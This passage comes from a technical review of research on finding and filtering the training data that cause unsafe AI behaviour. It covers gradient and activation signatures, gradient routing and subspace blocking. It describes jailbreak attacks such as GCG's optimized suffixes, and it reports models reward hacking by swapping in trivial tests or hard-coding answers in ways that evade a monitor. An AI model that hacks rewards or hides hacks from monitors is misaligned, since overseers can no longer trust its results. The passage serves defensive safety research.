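where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If bad examples are rare, removing the top 20% of the data means removing everything that scores above 0.84, because 20% of the good examples lie there. The filter then catches a share Φ(d − 0.84) of the bad examples. An AUC of 0.865, for instance, gives d = 1.56 and a share of Φ(0.72), or about 76%.

The table applies this to the AUCs that Reddy and colleagues measured for insecure code. The last column assumes that 1% of the data is bad before filtering.

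| Scoring model and harmful answers | AUC | Bad examples caught | Bad share of the remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral, its own answers | 0.865 | 76% | 0.30% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, its own answers | 0.604 | 32% | 0.85% |
| Original Qwen, fine-tuned Qwen's answers | 0.552 | 26% | 0.93% |
| Random removal | 0.5 | 20% | 1.00% |
| Original Mistral, fine-tuned Mistral's answers | 0.431 | 14% | 1.08% |
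| Fine-tuned Qwen, Mistral's answers | 0.247 | 3.5% | 1.21% |

In the last row, the data are worse after filtering than before. A developer can make up for a weak ranking by removing more data, but the amount required quickly becomes large. With an AUC of 0.604, catching 76% of the bad examples would mean removing about 64% of the data.

Random drift weakens a filter much less than a reversed sign does. Suppose an old score is the fresh score plus noise unrelated to harm, and the two scores correlate at ρ among examples of the same kind. The gap d then shrinks to ρd. A filter that would catch 76% with fresh scores still catches 71% if ρ is 0.9 and 54% if ρ is 0.6. Recomputing the gradients of the top-ranked examples, as Su and colleagues did, should recover most of the loss.

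The calculation treats all bad examples as equally harmful. In Paulo and colleagues' filtering experiments, some were more harmful than others, so a filter that catches the worst third of the bad data may prevent more than a third of the harm.

### Harmless-looking data that weakens refusals

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, investigated why fine-tuning on harmless data can make a chat model easier to jailbreak. They took two sets of ordinary instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly, and used keyword searches to remove openly harmful content. Then they scored the remaining examples with the original Llama-2-7B-Chat:

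score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe.

Here g_harm is the average gradient of ten harmful answers about illegal activities, and g_safe is the average gradient of safe answers to the same requests. He et al. normalized the gradients and used only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether the model is refusing or complying.

They fine-tuned the model on 100 examples at a time and then gave it 520 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model rated as fully harmful, averaged over five seeds:

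| Training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| Highest-scoring | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| Lowest-scoring | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| Highest-scoring, without g_safe | 46.6 | 4.9 |
| Lowest-scoring, without g_safe | 53.1 | 47.9 |

The highest-scoring Alpaca examples did as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which led to a rate of 65.8%. Many of them were lists, bullet points or math problems. But when the ranking didn't use the safe answers, the lowest-scoring examples did about as much damage as the highest-scoring ones on Alpaca, and far more on Dolly.

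Training took only 25 steps (five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20), which left little time for drift, so the original model's gradients were probably still a fair guide at the end. He et al. report that the selected examples also weakened other models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, so part of the ranking carried over.

However, picking the 100 most harmful examples is easier than filtering, because only the very top of the ranking has to be right, whereas a filter has to catch most of the harmful data. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, tested removal on a small scale. In one setting, models were safer when retrained without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest than without the 30 that the safety classifier WildGuard ranked highest.

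### Filtering almost a million examples

Reddy and colleagues filtered Tulu 3, a large public collection of fine-tuning examples. They used a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to score each example against their clusters of unsafe answers. They then removed the highest-scoring 20%, named the remaining data SafeTulu, and fine-tuned other models on it.

They compared this with training on all the data and with three other ways of removing 20%: at random, using a judge model's safety rating of each example's text, and using a version of He and colleagues' method, which subtracts the gradients of safe answers from those of harmful ones.

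To test the models, they used an attack called GCG, which appends a string of characters to a harmful request and optimizes the string until the model is likely to comply. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three seeds:

| Model | All data | Random removal | Judge model | Harmful minus safe answers | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
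| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

For Qwen, the fall from 47.7% to 37.0% is a relative reduction of 22%. SafeTulu also had the lowest attack success rate on all four models under ActorBreaker, a second attack that approaches the harmful request through a series of innocent-looking questions. For Qwen, the rate was 36.3% instead of 43.0%. Scores for math, coding, medicine and general knowledge mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

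Some of the individual differences are uncertain. For example, Olmo's five-point advantage over the judge model has a standard error of about 3.3 points. But the differences are consistent across models and attacks, so the overall result is unlikely to be due to chance.

The benefit depended on how much data Reddy and colleagues removed. For Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate of GCG fell from 38.0% with no removal to 35.0% at 5%, 33.7% at 10% and 30.3% at 20%, then rose to 39.0% at 40%. They suggest that once the harmful examples are gone, the filter starts removing data that support safety.

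The bell-curve model makes this plausible. With an AUC of 0.865, removing 40% of the data instead of 20% would catch 90% of the bad examples instead of 76%. The second 20% removed would therefore contain only 14% of the bad examples but 20% of the good ones, including some that teach the model to refuse. But no run removed a random 40% of the data, so part of the rise could come from training on less data.

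Even at 20%, the filter removed some data that looked useful. It removed 39% to 41% of two subsets built around jailbreaks and harmful requests, including plain refusals. A refusal to help with illegal pornography shares its topic with unsafe answers on that subject, and nothing in the target corrects for that overlap. Subtracting the gradients of safe answers should help, but the method that did this performed worse than SafeTulu, possibly because it averaged all the unsafe answers together instead of clustering them. A natural next step is to use clusters and subtract the gradients of matching safe answers.

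The filter also removed 7.9% of one math subset and 19.4% of a similar-looking one, while the judge model removed about 15.5% of both. Reddy and colleagues see this as a sign that gradients contain information that the text doesn't show. But the uneven filtering also changed the mix of subsets, which alone could have made the models safer. Randomly removing the same share of each subset as the filter did would show how much of the benefit came from the choice of individual examples.

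### Why this signature transferred

SafeTulu's scores came from one small Qwen model with no further fine-tuning, but they also helped Llama and Olmo models. By contrast, the signature of insecure code did not transfer reliably between Qwen and Mistral. Reddy and colleagues attribute this difference to the more direct link between ordinary fine-tuning data and unsafe answers.

This makes sense if the scoring model already distinguishes complying with a harmful request from refusing it. Training examples that encourage compliance could then have gradients similar to those of unsafe answers even before the model becomes misaligned.

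The two tests also differ in how finely the ranking must distinguish examples. The scores have to tell closely matched examples apart to separate insecure from secure code, but they could improve Tulu 3 a lot just by distinguishing broad types of data. Differences between broad types are more likely to persist from model to model.

The borrowed scores helped, but Reddy and colleagues did not compare SafeTulu with filters based on each trained model's own gradients, so those filters may have worked better.

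### Removing noise from the target

Noise in a signature lowers the AUC, as drift does, but may be easier to fix. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (ICML 2026) points out that most tokens in an unsafe text are harmless. These tokens, such as stop words and ordinary facts, make the text fluent but dominate its average gradient or activation.

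Suppose five of an answer's 100 tokens make it unsafe. If each of these has the gradient (0, 1) and each neutral token has the gradient (1, 0), the answer's average gradient is (0.95, 0.05). Its cosine similarity with the average gradient of a harmless answer, (1, 0), is 0.999. Without the neutral tokens, the unsafe answer's average would be (0, 1) and the cosine similarity would be zero.

The method reduces this noise in both the training examples and the target. It improved detection of jailbreak data and gender bias, and outperformed methods based mostly on moderation classifiers. A cleaner signature can still drift, but it can drift further before it becomes useless. A filter that started with an AUC of 0.95 would still catch 71% of the bad examples if ρ fell to 0.6.

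### When filtering does no better than chance

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee tried to filter out traits that a model acquires in broad fine-tuning. They trained a LoRA adapter on a version of OLMo 3 7B that had not yet gone through its ordinary fine-tuning, using about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the public fine-tuning data. They picked seven behaviors that appeared or increased during this training, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

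For each behavior, they ranked the training examples in four ways:

- **Gradients:** EK-FAC, the approximate influence function that Paulo and colleagues used.
- **Probe:** a linear classifier that separates the activations of answers with the behavior from those of answers without it.
- **Activation shift:** the similarity between the way fine-tuning changed the activations on a training example and the way it changed them on questions that elicit the behavior.
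- **Judge:** a language model that reads each example and rates its likely effect.

Then they removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the adapter and tested it on 100 questions per behavior. Except for refusal, none of the methods was generally better than random removal. In one case the probe seemed to work only because the model had failed to learn to act as an assistant.

Only about 0.2% of the training examples, or roughly 50, contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% of examples did not make the model say it less. The post doesn't report how many of these roughly 50 examples the filters caught. The judge may well have missed some, because it was prompted to ignore each example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging.

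Drift can't explain why the judge failed, because the judge reads the text and doesn't use the model's gradients. Another experiment suggests a better explanation. When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning problems, most of the behaviors still appeared. They suspect the model had already learned these behaviors as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant data brings out that persona.

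Refusal, by contrast, didn't increase at all with coding data alone, and adding the 25% of examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal brought it back. A small part of the data apparently teaches refusal, so a filter has specific examples to remove.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported in June 2026 that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. They studied three traits in Gemini (negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived test) and considered seven possible explanations.

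### The narrow control and the objections

To check their methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They removed half the data with each method and measured emergent misalignment after retraining:

| What they removed | Share of the financial advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random half | 50.3% | 13.9% |
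| Top half by EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Top half by activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Top half by probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Top half by judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| All the financial advice | 100% | 0% |

The control shows that filtering can work when one source of data causes the misbehavior, but the gradient method, EK-FAC, was the weakest. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the difference between EK-FAC and random removal is within sampling error. EK-FAC removed more of the bad advice than the activation method but left a more misaligned model, so it probably missed many of the most harmful examples.

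This is surprising because EK-FAC worked well for Paulo and colleagues. The two studies may differ in their targets, since Paulo and colleagues contrasted misaligned with aligned answers to the same questions, while Rosser and Lee describe no such contrast.

Commenters on the post raised several objections:

- One attempted a quick replication of the bold-formatting experiment. Rosser and Lee had removed the bold markers from the training data without reducing the model's use of bold. The commenter found that removing them from the right data did help, and that the model already used bold in 69% of answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The commenter warned that the replication could be wrong in subtle ways.
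- Another pointed out that OLMo's earlier training already includes data much like the fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee had therefore repeated some tests from an earlier checkpoint, before that stage. Filtering worked somewhat better there, especially for validating feelings.
- A third agreed that fine-tuning may strengthen a whole persona, and suggested that the cues are spread through the text in ways that people can't interpret. In the reply, one of the researchers said that a similar earlier result might instead come from subtle meanings that an expert could spot.

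In another exchange, the team accepted that the results don't apply to filtering pretraining data. The short training run is another limitation, because only 49% of the resulting model's responses were usable as assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published OLMo model. A retrained model may therefore show less of a behavior just because it is a worse assistant.

### How to tell the explanations apart

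A filter can fail because the signature has drifted, but also for three other reasons. The scores may have been poor from the start. The data may be redundant, so that the examples the filter misses are enough to teach the behavior. Or nearly all the data may contribute a little to the behavior.

Even a good signature can fail if the data contains many more examples of a behavior than the model needs to learn it. Suppose 1,000 examples teach a behavior and any 100 of them would be enough. A filter with an AUC of 0.865 that removes the top 20% of the data leaves about 240 of them, so the model still learns the behavior. To leave fewer than 100, the filter would have to remove about 39% of the data. This may be a realistic problem, because Reddy and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed to compromise a model stays nearly constant as the data set grows.

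An experiment could separate all four explanations. Researchers would need a behavior for which they can label the examples that obviously teach it. They would compute one signature from the original model and recompute another during training, with the same target answers. Then they would retrain with several seeds after each of four removals, and compare the results with random removal of the same size:

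| Explanation | Top examples by old signature | Top examples by fresh signature | Three quarters of the labeled examples | All labeled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No effect | Behavior falls | Behavior falls | Behavior falls |
| Poor scores | No effect | No effect | Behavior falls | Behavior falls |
| Redundant data | No effect | No effect | No effect | Behavior falls |
| Diffuse causes | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

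More than one explanation can apply to the same behavior, so real results would be less clear-cut. Comparing the old signature with the fresh one is most informative, because only drift would produce a difference. None of the filtering experiments above includes this comparison with retraining.

When Rosser and Lee removed all the financial advice as a control, the misalignment disappeared. Removing about three quarters of it with the probe nearly eliminated the misalignment too, so redundancy and diffuse causes can't explain why EK-FAC failed. The remaining explanation is either poor scores or drift. For the broad behaviors, the success of training on coding data alone is evidence for diffuse causes.

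### Are activations steadier or only cheaper?

*Concept Influence* keeps the gradients of the training examples but changes the target. In place of a harmful answer, it uses a direction v in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". Let f = v · a measure how strongly the activations a on a test example point in that direction. The influence function then estimates how much f would rise if training example z counted slightly more:

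score(z) = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

This makes the target less dependent on the wording of particular answers. It doesn't prevent drift, because ∇f and g(z) both depend on the weights.

The paper also derives two shortcuts that need no weight gradients. The first, projection difference, measures how much further the activations point along v for the training answer than for the model's own answer. The second, the vector filter, omits this comparison and uses only v · a for the training answer.

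The researchers tested all of these methods on four data sets that were half harmless and half harmful, then retrained without the highest-scoring examples. The full method worked best on all four. The shortcuts did better than ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. But the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples when they were wrong answers to math problems.

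For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference took 142, and the full method took 1,170, not counting the curvature calculation. On a set of real conversations, the vector filter did best overall. Training Qwen2-7B on all the conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

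*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) argues that weight gradients are too noisy and take too much computation. Its method instead uses activations and their gradients to trace harmful content, backdoors and contaminated knowledge.

The most direct comparison with gradients comes from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the accepted answer in a pair to the rejected one. As an unwanted side effect, the trained model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the request included an instruction such as a word limit.

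They built a probe from 150 such requests. For each request, they ran the checkpoint from before this training on both the new harmful answer and the old refusal, and took the difference between its activations on the two. The probe was the average of these differences. They then scored each of 378,000 training pairs by the cosine between the probe and the difference in activations between the pair's accepted and rejected answers.

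Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe scored highest and retraining cut the harmful behavior by 63%, more than using a judge model or a version of LESS did. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut it by 78%. With the smallest removal, however, LESS and the judge did better than the probe, so gradients may have been better at finding the very worst examples.

The comparison was fair to LESS. Its target used the same 150 requests and contrasted harmful with harmless answers, and it computed gradients at several warmup checkpoints. The probe needed one checkpoint and about 12 GPU-hours, while LESS needed 128 GPU-hours.

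One reason to expect activations to be steadier than gradients is that a gradient depends on the model's error, which shrinks or even changes sign as the model learns. The vector filter ignores the error, so it can't tell when training on an answer would change little because the model already gives such answers. Any score that accounts for what the model has already learned has to change as the model learns more. Projection difference, for example, corrects for it with the model's own answer, which changes during training.

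The evidence that activations are steadier than gradients in practice is weak. The success of Goodfire's probe shows that activations from one early checkpoint can be enough, but this could be because activations are less noisy or because they drift less. *From Behavior to Provenance* found that rankings by internal representations were less reproducible than rankings by gradients. In He and colleagues' experiments, selecting data by activations worked slightly better than selecting it by gradients on Alpaca (71.0% harmful answers instead of 66.5%) but much worse on Dolly (31.8% instead of 53.3%). Activation methods clearly need less compute and are sometimes more accurate. To show that they are also steadier, researchers would have to score the same examples with both methods at several checkpoints and correct each method's rank correlations for its own noise.

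### Filtering in practice

For now, the safest approach is to score the data with the model that will be trained on them, after a warmup on a sample. LESS selected better data after a warmup, and in Paulo and colleagues' experiments, a model's own scores generally worked better than another model's. For emergent misalignment, a short warmup may not be enough, because the useful signal may appear only once the model misbehaves. A developer might then have to complete one training run, score the data with the resulting model, and retrain from the original weights.

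SafeTulu is an exception because its scores came from a small model that was not being trained. This approach can make sense for a very large data set, but only retraining can confirm that it works for a particular behavior and target model.

Before removing anything, the developer should check the sign of the scores on labeled examples. With 50 good and 50 bad examples, an AUC at chance level has a standard error of about 0.06. That is small enough to detect a reversal like Qwen's 0.247, but not to reliably distinguish 0.604 from chance.

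The final test is to retrain with several seeds and compare models trained on the filtered data with models trained after removing the same amount of data at random. Developers should try several removal fractions, because removing 20% worked best for SafeTulu and removing 40% gave no benefit. They should choose the fraction with one set of test questions and measure the result with another, or the filter will look better than it is.

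If the model produces its own training data, as in reinforcement learning, its new answers have no scores yet. With Gradient Fingerprint, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by stopping reinforcement learning before filtering the answers. A developer who continues reinforcement learning would need to score each new batch, preferably with a signature computed from the current model.

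## Can gradients be routed or blocked by their signature?

A developer who doesn't want to discard data can train on all of it and control which weights each example changes. One way is to label the harmful examples and let them update only a part of the network that the developer later deletes. The other is to compare each gradient with a known harmful direction during training, then redirect the gradient or remove the matching component. Only the second method needs a gradient signature, and the signature has to hold at every step where the training code uses it.

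### Routing by label

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the label-based design. Ordinary training runs an example forward through the network to get the loss, then works backward to get the gradients. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged but multiplies the gradients in the backward pass by a mask that depends on the example. Suppose two units in a layer output 0.4 and 0.7, and the loss has gradients of 2 and 3 with respect to those outputs. With the mask (0, 1), the outputs stay the same but the gradients become 0 and 3, so the example no longer changes the weights that feed the first unit.

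To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues use three steps:

1. **Expand:** add new units to some of the layers.
2. **Route:** train the model, but on selected words in the unwanted examples, reduce the learning rate for the original units in those layers, sometimes to below zero.
3. **Ablate:** delete the new units, then briefly fine-tune on the other data to repair the damage.

The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* compares the two methods on a small model trained on children's stories, treating every story that mentions forests, trees or woodlands as unwanted. When only some of these stories were labeled, routing removed more of the model's ability to predict them than filtering did. With half of them labeled, routing raised the loss on such stories by about 0.5, compared with about 0.3 for filtering.

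### Why unlabeled examples follow

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once training on the labeled examples has built useful features in the routed region, the model also uses those features on similar unlabeled examples, so it has less need to learn them elsewhere.

A model with two weights shows part of the reason. Its prediction is r + s, and both weights start at 0. The unwanted behavior is to predict 1, and the developer will delete s after training. A labeled example updates only s, and an unlabeled one updates both weights equally. If 80% of the examples have labels and the order is random, s moves five times as fast as r. Both stop when the prediction reaches 1, with s at about 0.83 and r at 0.17, so deleting s leaves 17% of the behavior. If a filter removed the labeled 80% instead, the model would learn the whole behavior from the other 20%. Routing does better here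 because the labeled examples reduce the error that the unlabeled ones would otherwise correct.

The routed region can also receive a larger share of each update. Suppose the prediction is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and labeled examples have already raised the routed weights, a₂ and b₂, to 0.5, while a₁ and b₁ are still at 0.05. The gradient of an unlabeled example is then ten times as large for a₂ and b₂ as for a₁ and b₁, and a small step changes a₂b₂ a hundred times as much as a₁b₁.

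Absorption can also be too broad. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one entry of the activations. After training, the words most closely tied to that entry included "California" and "Sacramento", but also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida".

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves some units and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted material and treats the data in three ways:

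| Data | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as unwanted | Uses the whole network | Only the reserved ones |
| Unlabeled | Uses the whole network | All |
| Labeled as wanted | Sets the reserved weights to zero | Only the others |

The method in the last row solves a problem that also appears in the two-weight model. Unlabeled examples of a useful skill would train r and s equally, so deleting s would remove half of the skill. Training with s set to zero makes r learn the whole skill.

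The method masks the gradients of the weights, whereas most of Cloud and colleagues' experiments mask the gradients of the units' outputs. Masking an output's gradient still lets unwanted data change the weights that lead out of the unit.

In the first test, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its ability in Spanish. When they deliberately left 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabeled, the final model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Leakage, the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million, was about 0.7%. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% until 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled, and it was lower in larger models over the tested range of 8 to 64 million weights. A filter has 100% leakage by definition, because every example it misses trains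 the whole model.

The second test trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so the labeling errors were realistic. The test compared selective masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given loss on other subjects, selective masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did.

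Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on biology until it had recovered the knowledge of an unfiltered model. They also included RMU, an unlearning method that corrupts a finished model's internal representations of a subject:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
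| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Selective masking was thus seven times as resistant as RMU but only about as resistant as filtering. This still suggests that it kept biology out of the other weights rather than just hiding it. It needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same loss on general knowledge.

### Does routing create a stable location?

When the data is labeled, routing sends the updates from unwanted examples to the same reserved weights throughout training. The gradients of those examples can change direction within those weights without affecting the method, so routing doesn't need a signature that already exists in the model.

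For unlabeled data, the location is stable only if absorption lasts. The leakage figures are the best evidence that it does, because they cover entire training runs, including any drift. The evidence on gradients is weaker. Shilov and colleagues gave new English and Spanish text, without masks, to a model trained with perfect labels and compared the size of the gradients relative to the weights. Spanish text mainly affected the reserved weights, and much more than English did, but the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that size alone can't explain the low leakage and that the gradients' direction probably matters too. They also measured a model in which the separation was already complete, so the result doesn't show how unlabeled examples behaved while the separation was forming.

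A commenter on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* estimated a 63% chance that a routed model would still learn the unwanted behavior to a significant degree, because gradients that flow back through the reserved weights could teach it to earlier layers. Selective masking prevents this for labeled data by zeroing the gradients of the other weights in every layer, although in the bilingual test Spanish text could still update the word embeddings. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), each module learns one restricted capability, but its data also deliberately update the shared core with a chosen probability. Raising this probability improves the capability but separates it less cleanly.

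These models were trained with routing from the start. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model has less control, because the unwanted behavior may already be present in weights that routing does not change.

### Routing reward hacks

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing to an existing model during reinforcement learning. Their method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to the frozen model, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor checks every answer for reward hacking. Flagged answers update only the adapter to be deleted, at double strength, and all other answers update both. The kept adapter also trains alone on a separate task without loopholes.

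GRAFT does not change the reward for flagged answers, so a hack earns no more reward when the monitor misses it. Lowering that reward teaches the model to hack in ways the monitor misses. GRAFT also doubles the flagged updates, because otherwise flagged answers would have less total effect on the model, which would act like a mild penalty.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles from Countdown-Code, in which the model returns both its solution and the test that checks it. The monitor caught every case where the model replaced the test with a trivial one, but missed all other hacks, such as removing one of the puzzle's rules from the test.

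| Model | Answers that were hacks |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged answers | about 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT, before deleting the adapter | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deleting it | 1.6% |

GRAFT's final model solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles honestly than it did before training. With the penalty, the model used hacks that the monitor can't detect, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest.

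This experiment barely tests absorption, because the undetectable hacks hardly ever occurred. The model already earned full reward with the trivial tests, so other hacks couldn't earn it more. In some of six toy tasks, however, a much smaller model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training, and deleting the adapter removed those too. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations, which correspond to the two small models above. The deleted adapter may already make such hacks likely, which leaves little error for the kept one to correct, or it may receive most of each update. They found little support for the second explanation, because gradient sizes didn't differ strongly between the adapters. So routing may work in fine-tuning for a simpler reason than absorption.

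They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When the prompt asked for hacks, the GRAFT model produced none on 99 test tasks, while the original model and a model trained only on honest sessions both hacked about 30% of the time. Surprisingly, routing with partial labels beat perfect filtering, possibly because honest sessions trained the kept adapter to counteract the other one, and that learned effect remained after the other was deleted. The comparison used one seed per method, so it needs repeating.

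Deleting the adapter also reduced a related kind of hacking that wasn't possible in the puzzles. On programming problems, the model with both adapters hacked 39.6% of the time, mostly by hard-coding the expected answers, compared with 11.5% for the model before reinforcement learning. Deleting the adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%. But in four of five versions with less familiar prompts, the adapter had almost no effect on hacking.

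GRAFT can also fail if the model produces only hacks, because the model then never practices the real task. Useful skills can end up in the adapter that the developer deletes. When the kept adapter was not trained separately, performance on the real task fell to nearly zero in two of the six toy tasks.

None of this requires a stable gradient signature, because the monitor reads each new answer. The monitor has to stay useful as the model's hacks change, but that problem is separate from gradient drift.

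### Letting a direction decide

The 2026 forum post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to replace the labels with a direction. The direction was the average difference in Qwen3-4B's activations or gradients between the hacking and honest solutions in a small set of synthetic pairs.

In an initial experiment, routing with the hacking direction reduced hacks from 32% to zero, but so did routing with a direction that contrasted vampires with werewolves. The hacks came from another source and the honest answers came from the model itself, so almost any meaningful direction could separate them.

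When all the answers came from the model itself, no direction was precise enough. The post scores each direction from 0 to 1, based on its precision and how many of the hacks it finds. With gradients, the score was 0.19 for handwritten pairs, 0.44 for pairs the model wrote and 0.37 for vampires and werewolves. A single direction didn't separate the answers well even when it was fitted to the true labels, which raised the score to only 0.57. Drift is unlikely to be the main problem, because this test seems to have used a single checkpoint.

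The post's next experiment used the direction only once, to set the initial weights of two adapters so that one would learn the hacks. After training, 53% of answers were hacks, and deleting that adapter lowered the share to 19.5%. But reversing the direction's sign gave a final rate of 22%. With only 32 test prompts, this difference is far too small to show that the sign mattered.

### Blocking a fixed subspace

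A direction can also specify what to block during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* contains the most direct comparison between blocking a direction in activations and blocking it in gradients. Nadaf used the subspace that separates a reckless writer from a careful one, extracted from the original model and never updated. It has up to four dimensions, out of 5,120, at each of three layers.

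If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, removing it from an activation h means replacing h with

h − QQᵀh.

Nadaf removed a fixed activation subspace at every step while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then tested the model without the removal. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. A fixed activation subspace can therefore remain effective throughout a fine-tuning run.

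But the model also stopped giving bad financial advice, which it had done 90% of the time without the intervention. The same judge's alignment ratings determine both figures, and any change that makes all answers more aligned would lower both, so this isn't independent evidence of damage. Still, the experiment doesn't show whether Nadaf removed misalignment in particular or a more general ability to play a bad character. The random subspace is also an imperfect control, because the model probably used it much less than the reckless-writer subspace.

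To block the same subspace in the weights, Nadaf trained LoRA adapters on the matrices that write into the residual stream. Each training step projected the subspace out of the gradient of the adapter's B matrix. The projection barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with it and 26.7% without it, and the model still learned to give bad advice.

The subspace may have been the wrong one for weights. Suppose the first entry of an activation represents recklessness. An early layer writes w into the second entry, and a later layer adds twice the second entry to the first. If training raises w from 0 to 1, recklessness rises by 2, even though training changed no weight that writes directly to the first entry. A projection that forbids updates along the first entry would not block this change. Finding the right weight direction requires the gradient of the recklessness entry with respect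 to w, which is 2. Nadaf did not compute the corresponding gradient on the real model.

Two other results support this explanation. In finished misaligned models, the reckless-writer component made up only 0.3% of the weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. When Nadaf kept only the gradient component inside the subspace, 11.5% of answers were misaligned. So the subspace can carry some misalignment, but training can produce misalignment without it.

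### Blocking the directions that finished models used

Nadaf also built a subspace from eight output directions shared by the weight changes of three finished models, which were trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In a new, unconstrained run on bad financial advice, 17% of the squared length of the adapters' B matrices lay in this subspace, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. The directions evidently recur from run to run, but they may not be specific to misbehavior, since Nadaf did not build the same kind of subspace from harmless fine-tunes.

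Blocking it had little effect on misalignment. The misalignment margin fell by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. The share of misaligned answers fell from 22.6% to 20.9%, which is within sampling error for 700 answers per model. But a similar margin for tasks such as writing a villain's dialogue or explaining malware fell from 9.3 to 3.5. Blocking the random subspace did no comparable damage.

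A direction can therefore recur in every run without being necessary for the behavior. If training can't use it, other directions may produce the same behavior. *Safety Anchor* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful data with the smallest possible LoRA adapters, fixing the A matrix of each at random values and training only B. Every random choice of A restored the harmful capabilities, although the resulting updates were nearly perpendicular to one another. Blocking a few fixed directions thus leaves many other ways to learn the same thing. The result doesn't mean that any single direction is enough, because each trial left all of B free to change.

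### Recomputing the direction at every step

Yet a defense that blocks only one direction at a time can work if it keeps recomputing that direction. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, consider a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants to stay safe even if some of the customers' data are harmful. At each step, the method computes the gradient u on the customer's data and the gradient a of a safety loss. If their dot product is negative, a step on the customer's data would raise the safety loss, so the method replaces u with

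u − (u · a / |a|²) a.

For example, if u is (3, −1) and a is (0, 2), the dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The method then adds a to the result, so each step also restores safety.

The safety loss measures how far the model's answers to 100 harmful prompts have moved from the original model's. At the start the two models are identical, so this loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The gradient becomes nonzero only once fine-tuning has changed the answers, and it then depends on those changes. Yi and colleagues therefore could not have computed a direction once from the original model.

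They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples of a sentiment task, some of which they replaced with harmful ones, and measured how often the model gave unsafe answers:

| Method | Unsafe answers, 5% harmful data | Unsafe answers, 25% harmful data | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
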